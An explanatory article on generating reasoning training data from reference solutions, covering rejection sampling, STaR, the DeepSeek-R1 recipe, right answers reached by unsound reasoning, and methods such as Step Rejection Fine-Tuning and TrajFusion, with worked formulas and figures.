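# Building reasoning data from reference solutions: rejection sampling, reconstruction and their effect on fine-tuned models

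## Reference solutions and reasoning traces

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working at length before answering, which makes them much more accurate on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. Developers train them to do this partly on examples of such working, which are scarce. Textbooks, exams and competitions supply many problems with correct answers, and often good written solutions, but people rarely write down the thinking that led to a solution. Paying them to do so is "prohibitively expensive", according to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), so researchers have turned to generating the reasoning automatically. One approach, building reasoning data from reference solutions, starts with a problem that already has a trusted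 answer or solution and produces the missing step-by-step text for a model to learn from.

### Learning from texts and learning from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which a model learns to reproduce given texts token by token. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

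$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the target text, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next target token given the problem and all previous target tokens. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one with probability 0.02 has a loss of about 3.9. For reasoning data, the target is the reasoning $r$ followed by the final answer $a$. The formula gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to a sound step or a weak one.

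The teacher is the model that writes the training texts, and the student is the model that learns from them. They may be the same model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no target text. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic checker rewards the attempts with the right final answer, and training makes those attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the model gets no reward and learns nothing from that problem. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to overcome this limit.

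To measure what a model can do with repeated tries, researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes three programming problems that the model solved on a single try with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten tries, the probability of at least one correct solution rises to about 0.84 for the second problem but only to 0.05 for the third. With a hundred tries, it reaches 0.39 for the third.

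In practice nobody knows $p$. Chen and colleagues therefore draw $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain a correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting $p = 1/4$ into the simpler formula gives 0.44, and that shortcut is biased. Fewer than $k$ attempts will not do either: *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that no unbiased estimate then exists.

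### What a dataset may hold

A dataset may hold a final answer, a reference solution or a reasoning trace for each problem. The final answer, also called the reference answer here, is usually a number or expression that a program can check. A reference solution is a trusted written solution that comes with the problem, and its last line is the reference answer. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working toward an answer, including false starts and checks.

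Many collections have answers and human-written solutions but no reasoning traces. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,409 problems from American mathematics competitions, with about two human-written solutions each but no traces. A program can check the answers to 4,780 of the problems. The collection also includes 310 proof problems, which have no short answer to check.

*CHIMERA* (2026) builds a dataset with reasoning traces from an open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, because closed commercial models show users only a condensed version of their thinking. The model writes a full trace for each problem, and *CHIMERA* compares the trace's final answer with the stored one. Traces that reach the right answer can be used for SFT. Problems without a correct trace stay in the dataset with only their answers, which is all that reinforcement learning needs.

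### One problem, written two ways

The two texts below are made-up illustrations based on a small problem, finding the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. The first is the kind of solution found in a textbook.

> **Reference solution (illustration).** 7^12 leaves 1, so 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^4, which is 9.

The second is the kind of trace a model might write when given only the question. Writing a trace this way is called forward generation.

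> **Forward trace (illustration).** 7^100 has 85 digits, so I won't use long division. The last digits of powers of 7 repeat: 7, 9, 3, 1. But that gives remainders for 10, not for 13, so I'll drop it and work out remainders for 13 directly, multiplying by 7 each time. 7^1 gives 7, 7^2 gives 49 − 39 = 10, 7^3 gives 70 − 65 = 5, 7^4 gives 35 − 26 = 9, 7^5 gives 63 − 52 = 11, and 7^6 gives 77 − 65 = 12. That is one short of 13, so it acts like −1. Squaring gives 1, so 7^12 leaves 1 and the remainders repeat every 12 steps. Now 100 = 12 × 8 + 6, so the answer matches 7^6, which is 12. Wait, 12 × 8 is 96, not 94. The leftover is 4, so the answer matches 7^4, which is 9. I'll check another way. 7^100 is (7^4)^25, so it leaves the same remainder as 9^25. 9^3 = 729 = 13 × 56 + 1, which leaves 1, and 25 = 3 × 8 + 1, so 9^25 also leaves 9. The answer is 9.

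The reference solution is correct and sufficient for a practised reader, but it omits the search that turned up the number 12, the failed last-digit idea, the small sum 100 = 12 × 8 + 4, and the second calculation that confirms the result. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses the term didactic shortcut for a step that an expert leaves out because a human reader can fill it in. The paper adds that expert solutions also lack the backtracking and self-correction found in some models' traces. People usually write up a solution after solving the problem, so they tend to put conclusions before the steps that support them.

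This matters a lot under the SFT loss. A student that trains on the reference solution has to predict the "12" in "7^12" from the question alone. In the trace, the same number follows six remainders and the remark that the last of them acts like −1, which together nearly determine it. Training will lower the loss in both cases, but with the bare solution the student can do this by memorising. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same warning about concise human solutions, and direct fine-tuning on expert solutions can even lower a model's performance.

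### The Meta Chain-of-Thought argument

The general form of this point comes from Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. A chain of thought is the usual name for written-out reasoning steps. Their term Meta Chain-of-Thought refers to the thinking that produces those steps in the first place. For a hard problem, they argue, the true process looks like this:

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a)$$

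The question is $q$, the solution steps are $s_1$ to $s_n$, and the answer is $a$. The $z$ terms are thoughts that the author never wrote down. The author writes the steps and the answer together after working out the approach. Textbooks and the web contain plenty of $q$, $s$ and $a$ but very little $z$.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line rotates about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats forever. The task is to show that, for some starting point and line, every point becomes the pivot infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and requires no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of contestants found it. It starts with a line that splits the points roughly in half, and the reader cannot see why until the later analysis of how the line moves. Most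 contestants tried convex hulls or graph theory, without success. The solution is easy to find online, but explanations of why those other approaches fail are very scarce.

A language model does a bounded amount of computation for each token, and writing out steps helps because it spreads a long calculation over many tokens. Xiang and colleagues argue that going directly from the question to the first line of a polished proof can therefore be too hard, just as going directly to the answer can be.

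The main evidence for this argument is a set of token counts from Yue and colleagues. Most of the 2024 models in the comparison wrote solutions about as long as human ones. OpenAI's o1 models, which were early reasoning models, wrote about as much as humans on the easiest problems and far more on the harder ones. These counts fit the argument but do not prove it. OpenAI kept the reasoning hidden, so outsiders could count the tokens but not read them, and a longer text need not record anything like a human solver's search. The counts for the hardest problems are also too low, because one of the two o1 models, o1-preview, hit its token limit on 64% of them.

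*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) offers firmer support with a proof, though for a toy case that treats reasoning as finding a path through a graph. $W$ branches lead off from a fork, each a chain of $K$ stages with $L$ parallel edges per stage, and the target lies at the end of one branch. The shortest correct paths stand in for gold-standard solutions. Because these paths contain no dead ends, SFT makes the model reliable at moving forward but leaves its backward moves unchanged. The model therefore wanders once it enters a wrong branch, and its expected search time grows like $W L^K$. A model trained with RLVR meets dead ends in its own attempts and learns to retreat, so its search time grows like $WK$. With 15 branches, 15 stages and 5 edges per stage, the RLVR model takes 900 steps, while $W L^K$ comes to about 460 billion.

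SFT on traces from the RLVR model also reduces the time to the order of $WK$, so the longer time is due to the training texts rather than SFT itself. Much of the gap arises because the model in the proof has no memory of where it has been. Wei and Kim show that a search aid that blocks repeat visits cuts the SFT model's time to the order of $WKL$.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to written text in general, which they regard as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They used GPT-4o-mini to insert unstated background and reasoning into mathematical web pages, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the result. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 5.74% after training on the raw pages. Training on synthetic step-by-step paraphrases of the pages gave 19.4%, so not all of the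 gain comes from recovered thoughts.

Missing thoughts are not the only problem, since having people write them down worked far less well than using a reasoning model's traces. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked experienced competition solvers to document their thinking in detail on 50 problems. Three revisions added labelled false starts, then special cases, and finally put the steps in the order in which a solver might discover them. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version gave single-attempt accuracy between 3.88% and 5.51% on a set of 256 competition problems. Fine-tuning it on 50 traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, for the same training problems gave 19.29%.

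Du and colleagues suspect that the mix of authors and styles hurt the human data, and fifty examples is a small sample. Still, the result counts somewhat against a simple reading of the Meta Chain-of-Thought argument, because text that includes the search can still be poor training data.

### When the solution is the whole process

Xiang and colleagues limit their argument to hard problems. They accept that textbook solutions in algebraic computation, counting and basic geometry follow the process that generates them, so a student who repeats the printed steps is doing what the author did.

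The remainder problem can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on who is solving it. By Fermat's little theorem, if p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Someone who knows the theorem sees immediately from the divisor 13 that 7^12 leaves remainder 1, so the one-line reference solution is close to the whole of their thinking. Someone who does not know it has to find the cycle by hand. The same solution can therefore be a complete record for one student model and leave out much of the reasoning another needs. Xiang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the distinction is not clear-cut and that a model can probably do part of the hidden thinking internally, without writing it. Missing reasoning should then matter most on problems near or beyond the limit of what the student can already do.

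### Two ways to supply the missing reasoning

One way is rejection sampling, in which a teacher writes many forward traces for the remainder problem and the developer keeps those that end in 9. The other is reconstruction, in which the model is given trusted material and writes the reasoning from it. That material may be only the answer, 9 (answer-conditioned generation), or the full reference solution, which the model rewrites as a longer trace (solution expansion).

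Wu and colleagues combine rejection sampling and reconstruction on hard problems. They keep the model's own correct attempts, and also show it part of the human solution as a hint and have it reason from the beginning. Sampling can only supply traces for problems the teacher sometimes solves. Reconstruction can also produce traces for problems the teacher never solves, but the writer of those traces has seen some or all of the solution before starting.

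## Rejection sampling: keeping the attempts that reach the reference answer

Rejection sampling, which uses the reference answer as a test, has four steps:

1. Give the teacher the question and draw several forward traces, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each trace, usually from a box or another fixed place at the end.
3. Compare it with the reference answer and discard the traces that do not match.
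4. Fine-tune the student on the question paired with the remaining traces.

For the 7^100 problem, the filter discards a trace whose final answer is 12 and keeps one in which the model corrects that mistake and answers 9. Many developers also remove near-duplicates and balance easy and hard problems before fine-tuning. The whole process is usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning.

### The acceptance rate and what it costs

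Let $\pi(r, a \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher, given problem $x$, writes reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the reference answer. The accepted traces then follow the distribution

$$q(r, a \mid x) = \frac{\pi(r, a \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^*]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{r} \pi(r, a^* \mid x)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[a = a^*]$ equals 1 when the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is the acceptance rate, the probability that one forward trace passes the test. Dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

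Suppose the teacher writes one correct trace with probability 0.06, another with probability 0.02, and otherwise gets the problem wrong. Then $Z$ is 0.08, and the two traces make up 75% and 25% of accepted traces. The first is three times as common as the second, as it was before filtering. Rejection sampling therefore adds no ideas beyond those the teacher already produces, and the accepted traces read like the teacher's ordinary writing.

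Getting one accepted trace takes $1/Z$ draws on average, which is 20 draws at $Z = 0.05$ and 100 at $Z = 0.01$. Developers usually fix the number of draws in advance, and the pass@k formula, with $Z$ as the success probability, then gives the chance of getting at least one accepted trace. With 16 draws, that chance is 56% at $Z = 0.05$ and 15% at $Z = 0.01$. Raising it to 95% at $Z = 0.01$ takes about 300 draws.

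An average acceptance rate can be a poor guide to how much sampling is needed, because rates differ so much between problems. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) drew 16 traces for each of 441 hard geometry problems from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and 24.2% of the traces had the right answer. If every problem had that acceptance rate, about 99% of them would get at least one right answer in 16 draws, but only 68.9% did. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a small mathematics model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in their sample and almost never solved another 18% or so. Drawing the same number of traces for every problem therefore produces far more correct traces than needed for the easy problems and few or none for the hardest.

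The formula also assumes a perfect checker. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that rule-based checkers can reject an equivalent answer, and that superficial cues can sway a language model acting as judge. Rejecting a correct answer only wastes draws, but each wrong answer the checker accepts adds a bad trace to the data, and the share of bad traces grows as $Z$ falls. If a checker passes 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of the accepted traces are wrong at $Z = 0.5$, rising to about half at $Z = 0.01$.

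### STaR's loop and its link to reinforcement learning

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), is an early and influential version of the method that uses the same model as teacher and student. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every training question. They kept the attempts with right answers, fine-tuned the model on them, and had the fine-tuned model attempt the whole set again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising, starting each round of fine-tuning from the original GPT-J instead of the latest version, to avoid overfitting.

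Filtering may look cruder than reinforcement learning, but the two are closely related. Let $J$ be the expected number of training problems that the model gets right:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,a) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}[a = a_i^*]\big]$$

To raise $J$, one needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ gives

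$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(r,a) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\mathbb{1}[a = a_i^*]\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid x_i)\big]$$

This is a policy gradient, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Failed attempts contribute nothing to the gradient, and each successful attempt moves the model in the same direction as SFT on that text, making the text more likely. Discarding failures and fine-tuning on the rest therefore approximates a policy-gradient step.

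It is only an approximation. STaR takes one attempt per problem, choosing the most likely token each time, where the formula calls for random samples. It also takes many training steps on one batch of attempts before collecting new ones. A further difference appears when the gradient is written in terms of accepted traces:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_i Z_i\; \mathbb{E}_{q_i}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid x_i)\big]$$

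The policy gradient weights each problem by its acceptance rate. If a dataset instead has one accepted trace per problem, a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries has the same weight as one it always solves.

As with RLVR in general, neither version learns anything from a problem the model never solves, where $Z_i$ is zero. Zelikman and colleagues observed this in integer addition, where the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had learned sums one digit shorter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the final training set covered only 25% of the available questions. The resulting model still reached 10.1% accuracy, compared with 5.8% for a model fine-tuned on all the answers without reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, accuracy was 68.8% with reasoning and 60.0% without.

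Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more attempts from GPT-J at a higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made things worse. Right answers with wrong reasoning became much more common, and the model's written working drifted into nonsense. Showing the model the answers to the questions it had failed worked better. Higher temperatures are not always harmful, though. Deng and colleagues sampled a stronger mathematics model at 0.7, one of the settings that had failed for GPT-J, and got useful data.

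### Rejection sampling in current training pipelines

Developers of reasoning models often run reinforcement learning first and rejection sampling afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a widely copied open reasoning model. The company began with SFT on a few thousand conversational reasoning traces, followed by RLVR. It then drew several responses per prompt from the resulting model, kept only the correct ones, and fine-tuned on these together with more general data. It finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

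The curated set holds 804,745 samples. About 395,000 are mathematics, with an average length of 6,094 tokens, about 211,000 are programming, and about 20,000 are science and logic. The remaining 178,000 cover general tasks such as writing, for which DeepSeek-AI did not use the same test. At 6,094 tokens per attempt, a mathematics problem with an acceptance rate of 0.01 would take about 600,000 tokens per accepted trace, assuming that failed attempts are as long as successful ones. Running RLVR first raises the acceptance rate and so reduces the number of tokens needed.

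When simple rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek-AI used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the response with the reference. The company also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the raw output was sometimes hard to read. The accepted traces were therefore selected for style as well as correctness. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba used the same recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, as did Xiaomi for MiMo.

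In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a team at Tencent uses rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning to train a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. After the first stage, which teaches the model to reason, the team draws four traces per question and applies three filters. The answer must score above a threshold set for the task. A language model then rejects traces that are incoherent or repetitive, or whose steps are not based on the image. The team also favours questions on which the remaining traces agree, treating agreement as evidence against a lucky guess.

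About a million traces remain. Like Zelikman and colleagues, the Tencent team then fine-tunes an earlier checkpoint, here the pre-trained model, because the model that wrote the traces narrowed during reinforcement learning. The second stage of reinforcement learning starts from this fine-tuned model.

### How often a right answer comes with unsound reasoning

Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning which leads to a right answer is better than reasoning which does not. As a statement about averages this is probably true, but it leaves room for many bad traces in the accepted set. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a five-option question 30% of the time and otherwise guesses. It passes the test with probability

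$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.44$$

Of that 44%, 14 percentage points come from luck, so about a third of the accepted traces reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. On a harder question, where the model reasons soundly only 2% of the time, the share of lucky traces among those accepted rises to 91%. Drawing more traces does not lower this share for any one question, and it can raise the share across the dataset by adding traces from harder questions, where more of the correct answers are lucky.

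Requiring agreement between draws helps filter out pure guessing. If the model picks at random, at least one of four traces passes 59% of the time, but all four pass only 0.16% of the time. But requiring agreement also removes questions that the model solves soundly but rarely.

On problems with open answers, solutions that reach the right answer contain flawed reasoning far more often than random guessing would explain. An answer to AIME, an American mathematics competition, is an integer from 0 to 999. If a model reasoned soundly 30% of the time and otherwise picked one of these integers at random, only about 0.2% of its accepted traces would be lucky guesses. *ProcessBench* (2024) reports the share of right-answer solutions with at least one erroneous step for four sets of mathematics problems: 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the olympiad-level collections OlympiadBench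 and Omni-MATH. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also found more flawed solutions on harder sets when people checked the working. The rate was higher still when they counted a problem as solved if any one of many attempts reached the right answer, which is how rejection sampling obtains its traces for hard problems.

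These figures come from older models. Newer ones do better but still have the problem. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. They counted any false claim as an error, even one that did not affect the result. These errors are also hard to spot. Physicists labelled most of the solutions and a pair of language models labelled all of them, but the two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution had an error only 79% of the time. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of those 24 solutions.

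*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports a lower rate with a looser test. Annotators compared each trace with the standard steps of a solution, and 66 of 996 right-answer traces (6.6%) scored 3 or less for process quality. By contrast, Yue and Qu used GPT-5.4 to check one right-answer trace for each of 195 geometry problems, and it judged only 12 to be supported by the given facts. Those traces came from a small model on problems chosen for their difficulty, and Yue and Qu do not present the result as an estimate for all of the model's traces.

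A program can check the traces when the problems are synthetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, 2026) trained models only on valid traces, using generated word problems whose exact solution quantities and dependencies are known. On problems like those in training, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, 31.6% of right answers came with an invalid trace. Over half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Training a model only on valid traces therefore does not guarantee that it will produce valid traces when it later acts as a teacher on harder problems.

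### Where the unsound traces come from

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined flawed solutions that reached the right answer, produced by a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR. They sorted the flaws into six types, and one solution can contain several.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that it is not zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
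| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Errors that do not matter | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

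A lenient teacher might forgive some of these flaws. Miracle Steps are more worrying because the answer seems to come from somewhere other than the working. To find out where, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It did so for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They suspect that many of the questions and answers were in the model's pre-training data and that it partly memorized them.

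This would explain why lucky answers are far more common than one in a thousand on AIME-style problems, although a list of 64 candidates is generous and the gap between 83% and 63% is based on few cases. The same study tested stronger models on 32 questions where every right answer from the small model had come from an unsound solution. Unsound solutions made up 4 of 29 right answers for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These questions were deliberately chosen to be hard, so the rates would be lower on an ordinary set.

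Checking only the final answer lets through both remembered and derived answers, and training then makes both more likely. Wang and colleagues warn that a model fine-tuned this way may learn answers more than methods. The best evidence that the test matters comes from reinforcement learning, where Mang and colleagues replaced the 0/1 reward with a score for the whole solution, based on a marking scheme for each problem. This reduced Miracle Steps, which are jumps to a correct answer without a valid derivation, by 71%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one solution that had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

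Accuracy on final answers is less sensitive to bad reasoning in the training data. Puduppully shuffled the tokens in 10% of the sentences in the training traces. The resulting models were nearly as accurate as before, even on unfamiliar problems, although none of their traces passed the check. *STaR*'s trouble with high temperatures shows that bad reasoning can also hurt accuracy, at least for a weak model training repeatedly on its own output. But a developer who measures only accuracy could miss a large drop in reasoning quality.

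A critic model that reads the steps, like the one in the Tencent pipeline, is the obvious but imperfect remedy. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to find errors in their physics traces, with and without the reference answer. Knowing the answer helped the models flag traces with wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped with unsound traces whose answers were right, which are the ones an answer check lets through.

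### Training on failed attempts

Rejection sampling also discards good reasoning whenever a mostly sound attempt reaches a wrong answer. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), for example, fine-tuning on model-written traces with wrong final answers worked better than fine-tuning on correct human-written ones. Two methods from 2026 are designed to recover some of this discarded reasoning.

The waste is greatest for agents, models that carry out long tasks by taking actions such as editing files and running tests. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) worked with about 25,000 software repair attempts, 61% of which had failed. They read 20 attempts by hand and judged that, even in the failures, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes.

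Their method keeps the failed attempts but does not train the student to reproduce the bad steps. A critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful without being told whether the attempt succeeded. The training loss for one attempt then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} w_t \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is token $j$ of the model's action at step $t$. The weight $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other, and every step in a successful attempt has weight 1. A harmful step stays in the text that the student reads, so the student can learn how to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

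Slinko and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter coding model from a pool of 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts. They tested each version on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. Training on all 10,000 attempts without masking solved 28.5% of the tasks. Rejection sampling, which used only the successes, solved 30.9%. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, which used all 10,000 attempts with masking, solved 32.2%. The extra data alone cannot explain its lead over rejection sampling, since training on the same data without masking gave the worst result.

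Step Rejection Fine-Tuning's lead over rejection sampling is still small. The margin is 1.3 points, and two training runs that differ only in random seed can be 1.1 points apart. A repeat using only failed attempts and several training runs does support the method, with masking adding 1.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.8). With seven attempts per task, however, both methods solved 45.8%. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning seems to have made the student more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve more of them.

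The critic is probably the weakest part. Measured against hand labels, it caught only 28% of the harmful steps, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. Also masking the steps it flagged in successful attempts lowered the score to 29.4%. Labelling the 5,000 failed attempts cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

Deng and colleagues take a different approach to mathematics problems with TrajFusion, which joins wrong attempts and a right one into a single training text. They draw 16 traces per problem and measure the error rate $r$ and the number of distinct wrong answers $u$. The number of wrong attempts to include is

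$$k = \min\big(k_{\max},\ \lfloor \alpha\, r\, u \rfloor\big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $k_{\max}$ are settings and the brackets mean rounding down. With $\alpha = 1$ as an illustration, a problem that the teacher gets wrong half the time, with four different wrong answers, contributes two failures. A problem with no errors contributes none, and the method reduces to ordinary rejection sampling. The most common wrong answers come first, and a short trace represents each one. A fixed sentence of reflection follows each failure, and the right attempt comes last.

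The student trains on every token of the joined text, including the mistakes, which Step Rejection Fine-Tuning would mask, so it learns to make an attempt, abandon it and try again. Du and colleagues had little success when human solvers wrote false starts into their solutions, but here a model generated the failed attempts.

With 100,000 training examples, TrajFusion raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 50.2% to 52.3% for DeepSeekMath-7B, and by about 3 points for LLaMA3-8B. With 15,000 examples, the gains were 3.0 and 6.1 points. TrajFusion and the baseline used the same problems and correct traces, but TrajFusion's joined texts are longer, so part of the gain may come from more training text. Another test suggests that the choice of failures also matters, because drawing them from different wrong answers beat repeating the most common one by 2.5 points on MATH when the number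 of failures was held equal.

TrajFusion still needs one correct attempt to end with. Deng and colleagues drop every problem on which all 16 traces fail, so the problems with the lowest acceptance rates mostly stay out of the training set.

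## Variety, difficulty and size: which correct traces to train on

Sampling usually produces far more accepted traces for easy questions than for hard ones, and a developer who trains on every accepted trace keeps that imbalance. The developer can instead keep only traces that differ from one another, sample more traces for hard questions, or train on a small, carefully chosen set.

### Distinct solutions and repeated ones

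Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested which accepted traces help. They fine-tuned models from Meta's LLaMA family on the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K and their human solutions, then drew 100 traces per question from each fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7. They accepted a trace only if it reached the reference answer and a Python program confirmed its calculations. Among traces with the same list of equations, they kept only one. They then added the remaining traces to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on both.

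Suppose a question asks for the cost of 3 pens at 4 dollars each and 3 notebooks at 2 dollars each. One trace computes 3 × 4 = 12, 3 × 2 = 6 and 12 + 6 = 18. Another computes 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 × 6 = 18. The method keeps both and drops any trace that repeats either set of calculations in different words. The test is crude, because it would also count the first trace as distinct from one that only calculates the cost of the notebooks before the pens.

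The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test questions, with the average number of correct and distinct traces per training question. The last column is for training on traces pooled from several models.

| Model | Human solutions only | With its own traces | Correct traces | Distinct traces | With pooled traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 | 49.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 | 50.3% |
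| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 | 52.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 | 55.4% |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 | 57.9% |

The largest model produced the most correct traces but did not improve when trained on them. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted the training questions, so most of its 88.7 correct traces per question repeated the same few calculations. Raising the temperature to 1.0 gave 4.77 distinct traces per question, still fewer than the smaller models produced at 0.7. Yuan and colleagues did not train on the traces sampled at 1.0.

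Another of their tests suggests that duplicates add little. Training on every correct trace, including duplicates, gave about the same accuracy as training on only the distinct ones. The distinct traces gave better results for three of the four models tested, and training on them took much less time.

Drawing more traces from one model finds new solutions slowly. For LLaMA-7B, going from 50 to 100 draws raised the number of distinct traces from 3.94 to 5.25. Pooling 100 draws from each of the four smaller models gave 12.84, and adding the 33B model's traces raised this only to 13.65. The pool raised the 33B model's accuracy to 57.9%, so that model could still learn from sampled traces when they included calculations missing from its own. But the pool was also several times larger, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from using several models and how much from having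 more distinct traces. Traces from the four smaller models did not improve LLaMA-65B.

Models trained on more varied traces also produced more varied solutions. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 traces per test question from the fine-tuned models and counted the different calculations that led to the right answer. Models trained only on human solutions rarely produced more than eight per question, while those trained on the pool produced large numbers on more of the questions.

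### Why a higher temperature helped one model and hurt another

A temperature of 0.7 worked for Yuan and colleagues, but it was one of the settings that made GPT-J worse in the STaR experiments. This may be because GPT-J was a weaker model. It solved 3.1% of GSM8K test questions when prompted with a few worked examples, while LLaMA-7B solved 35.9% after fine-tuning on human solutions. A weaker model's accepted traces include more correct answers reached by luck, so extra randomness would have done more damage to GPT-J's data.

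The calculation check is another possible explanation. Zelikman and colleagues filtered only on the final answer, and the damage was clearest in arithmetic, where a program could easily have rejected the meaningless working. But Yuan and colleagues do not report a run without their check, so its contribution is unknown.

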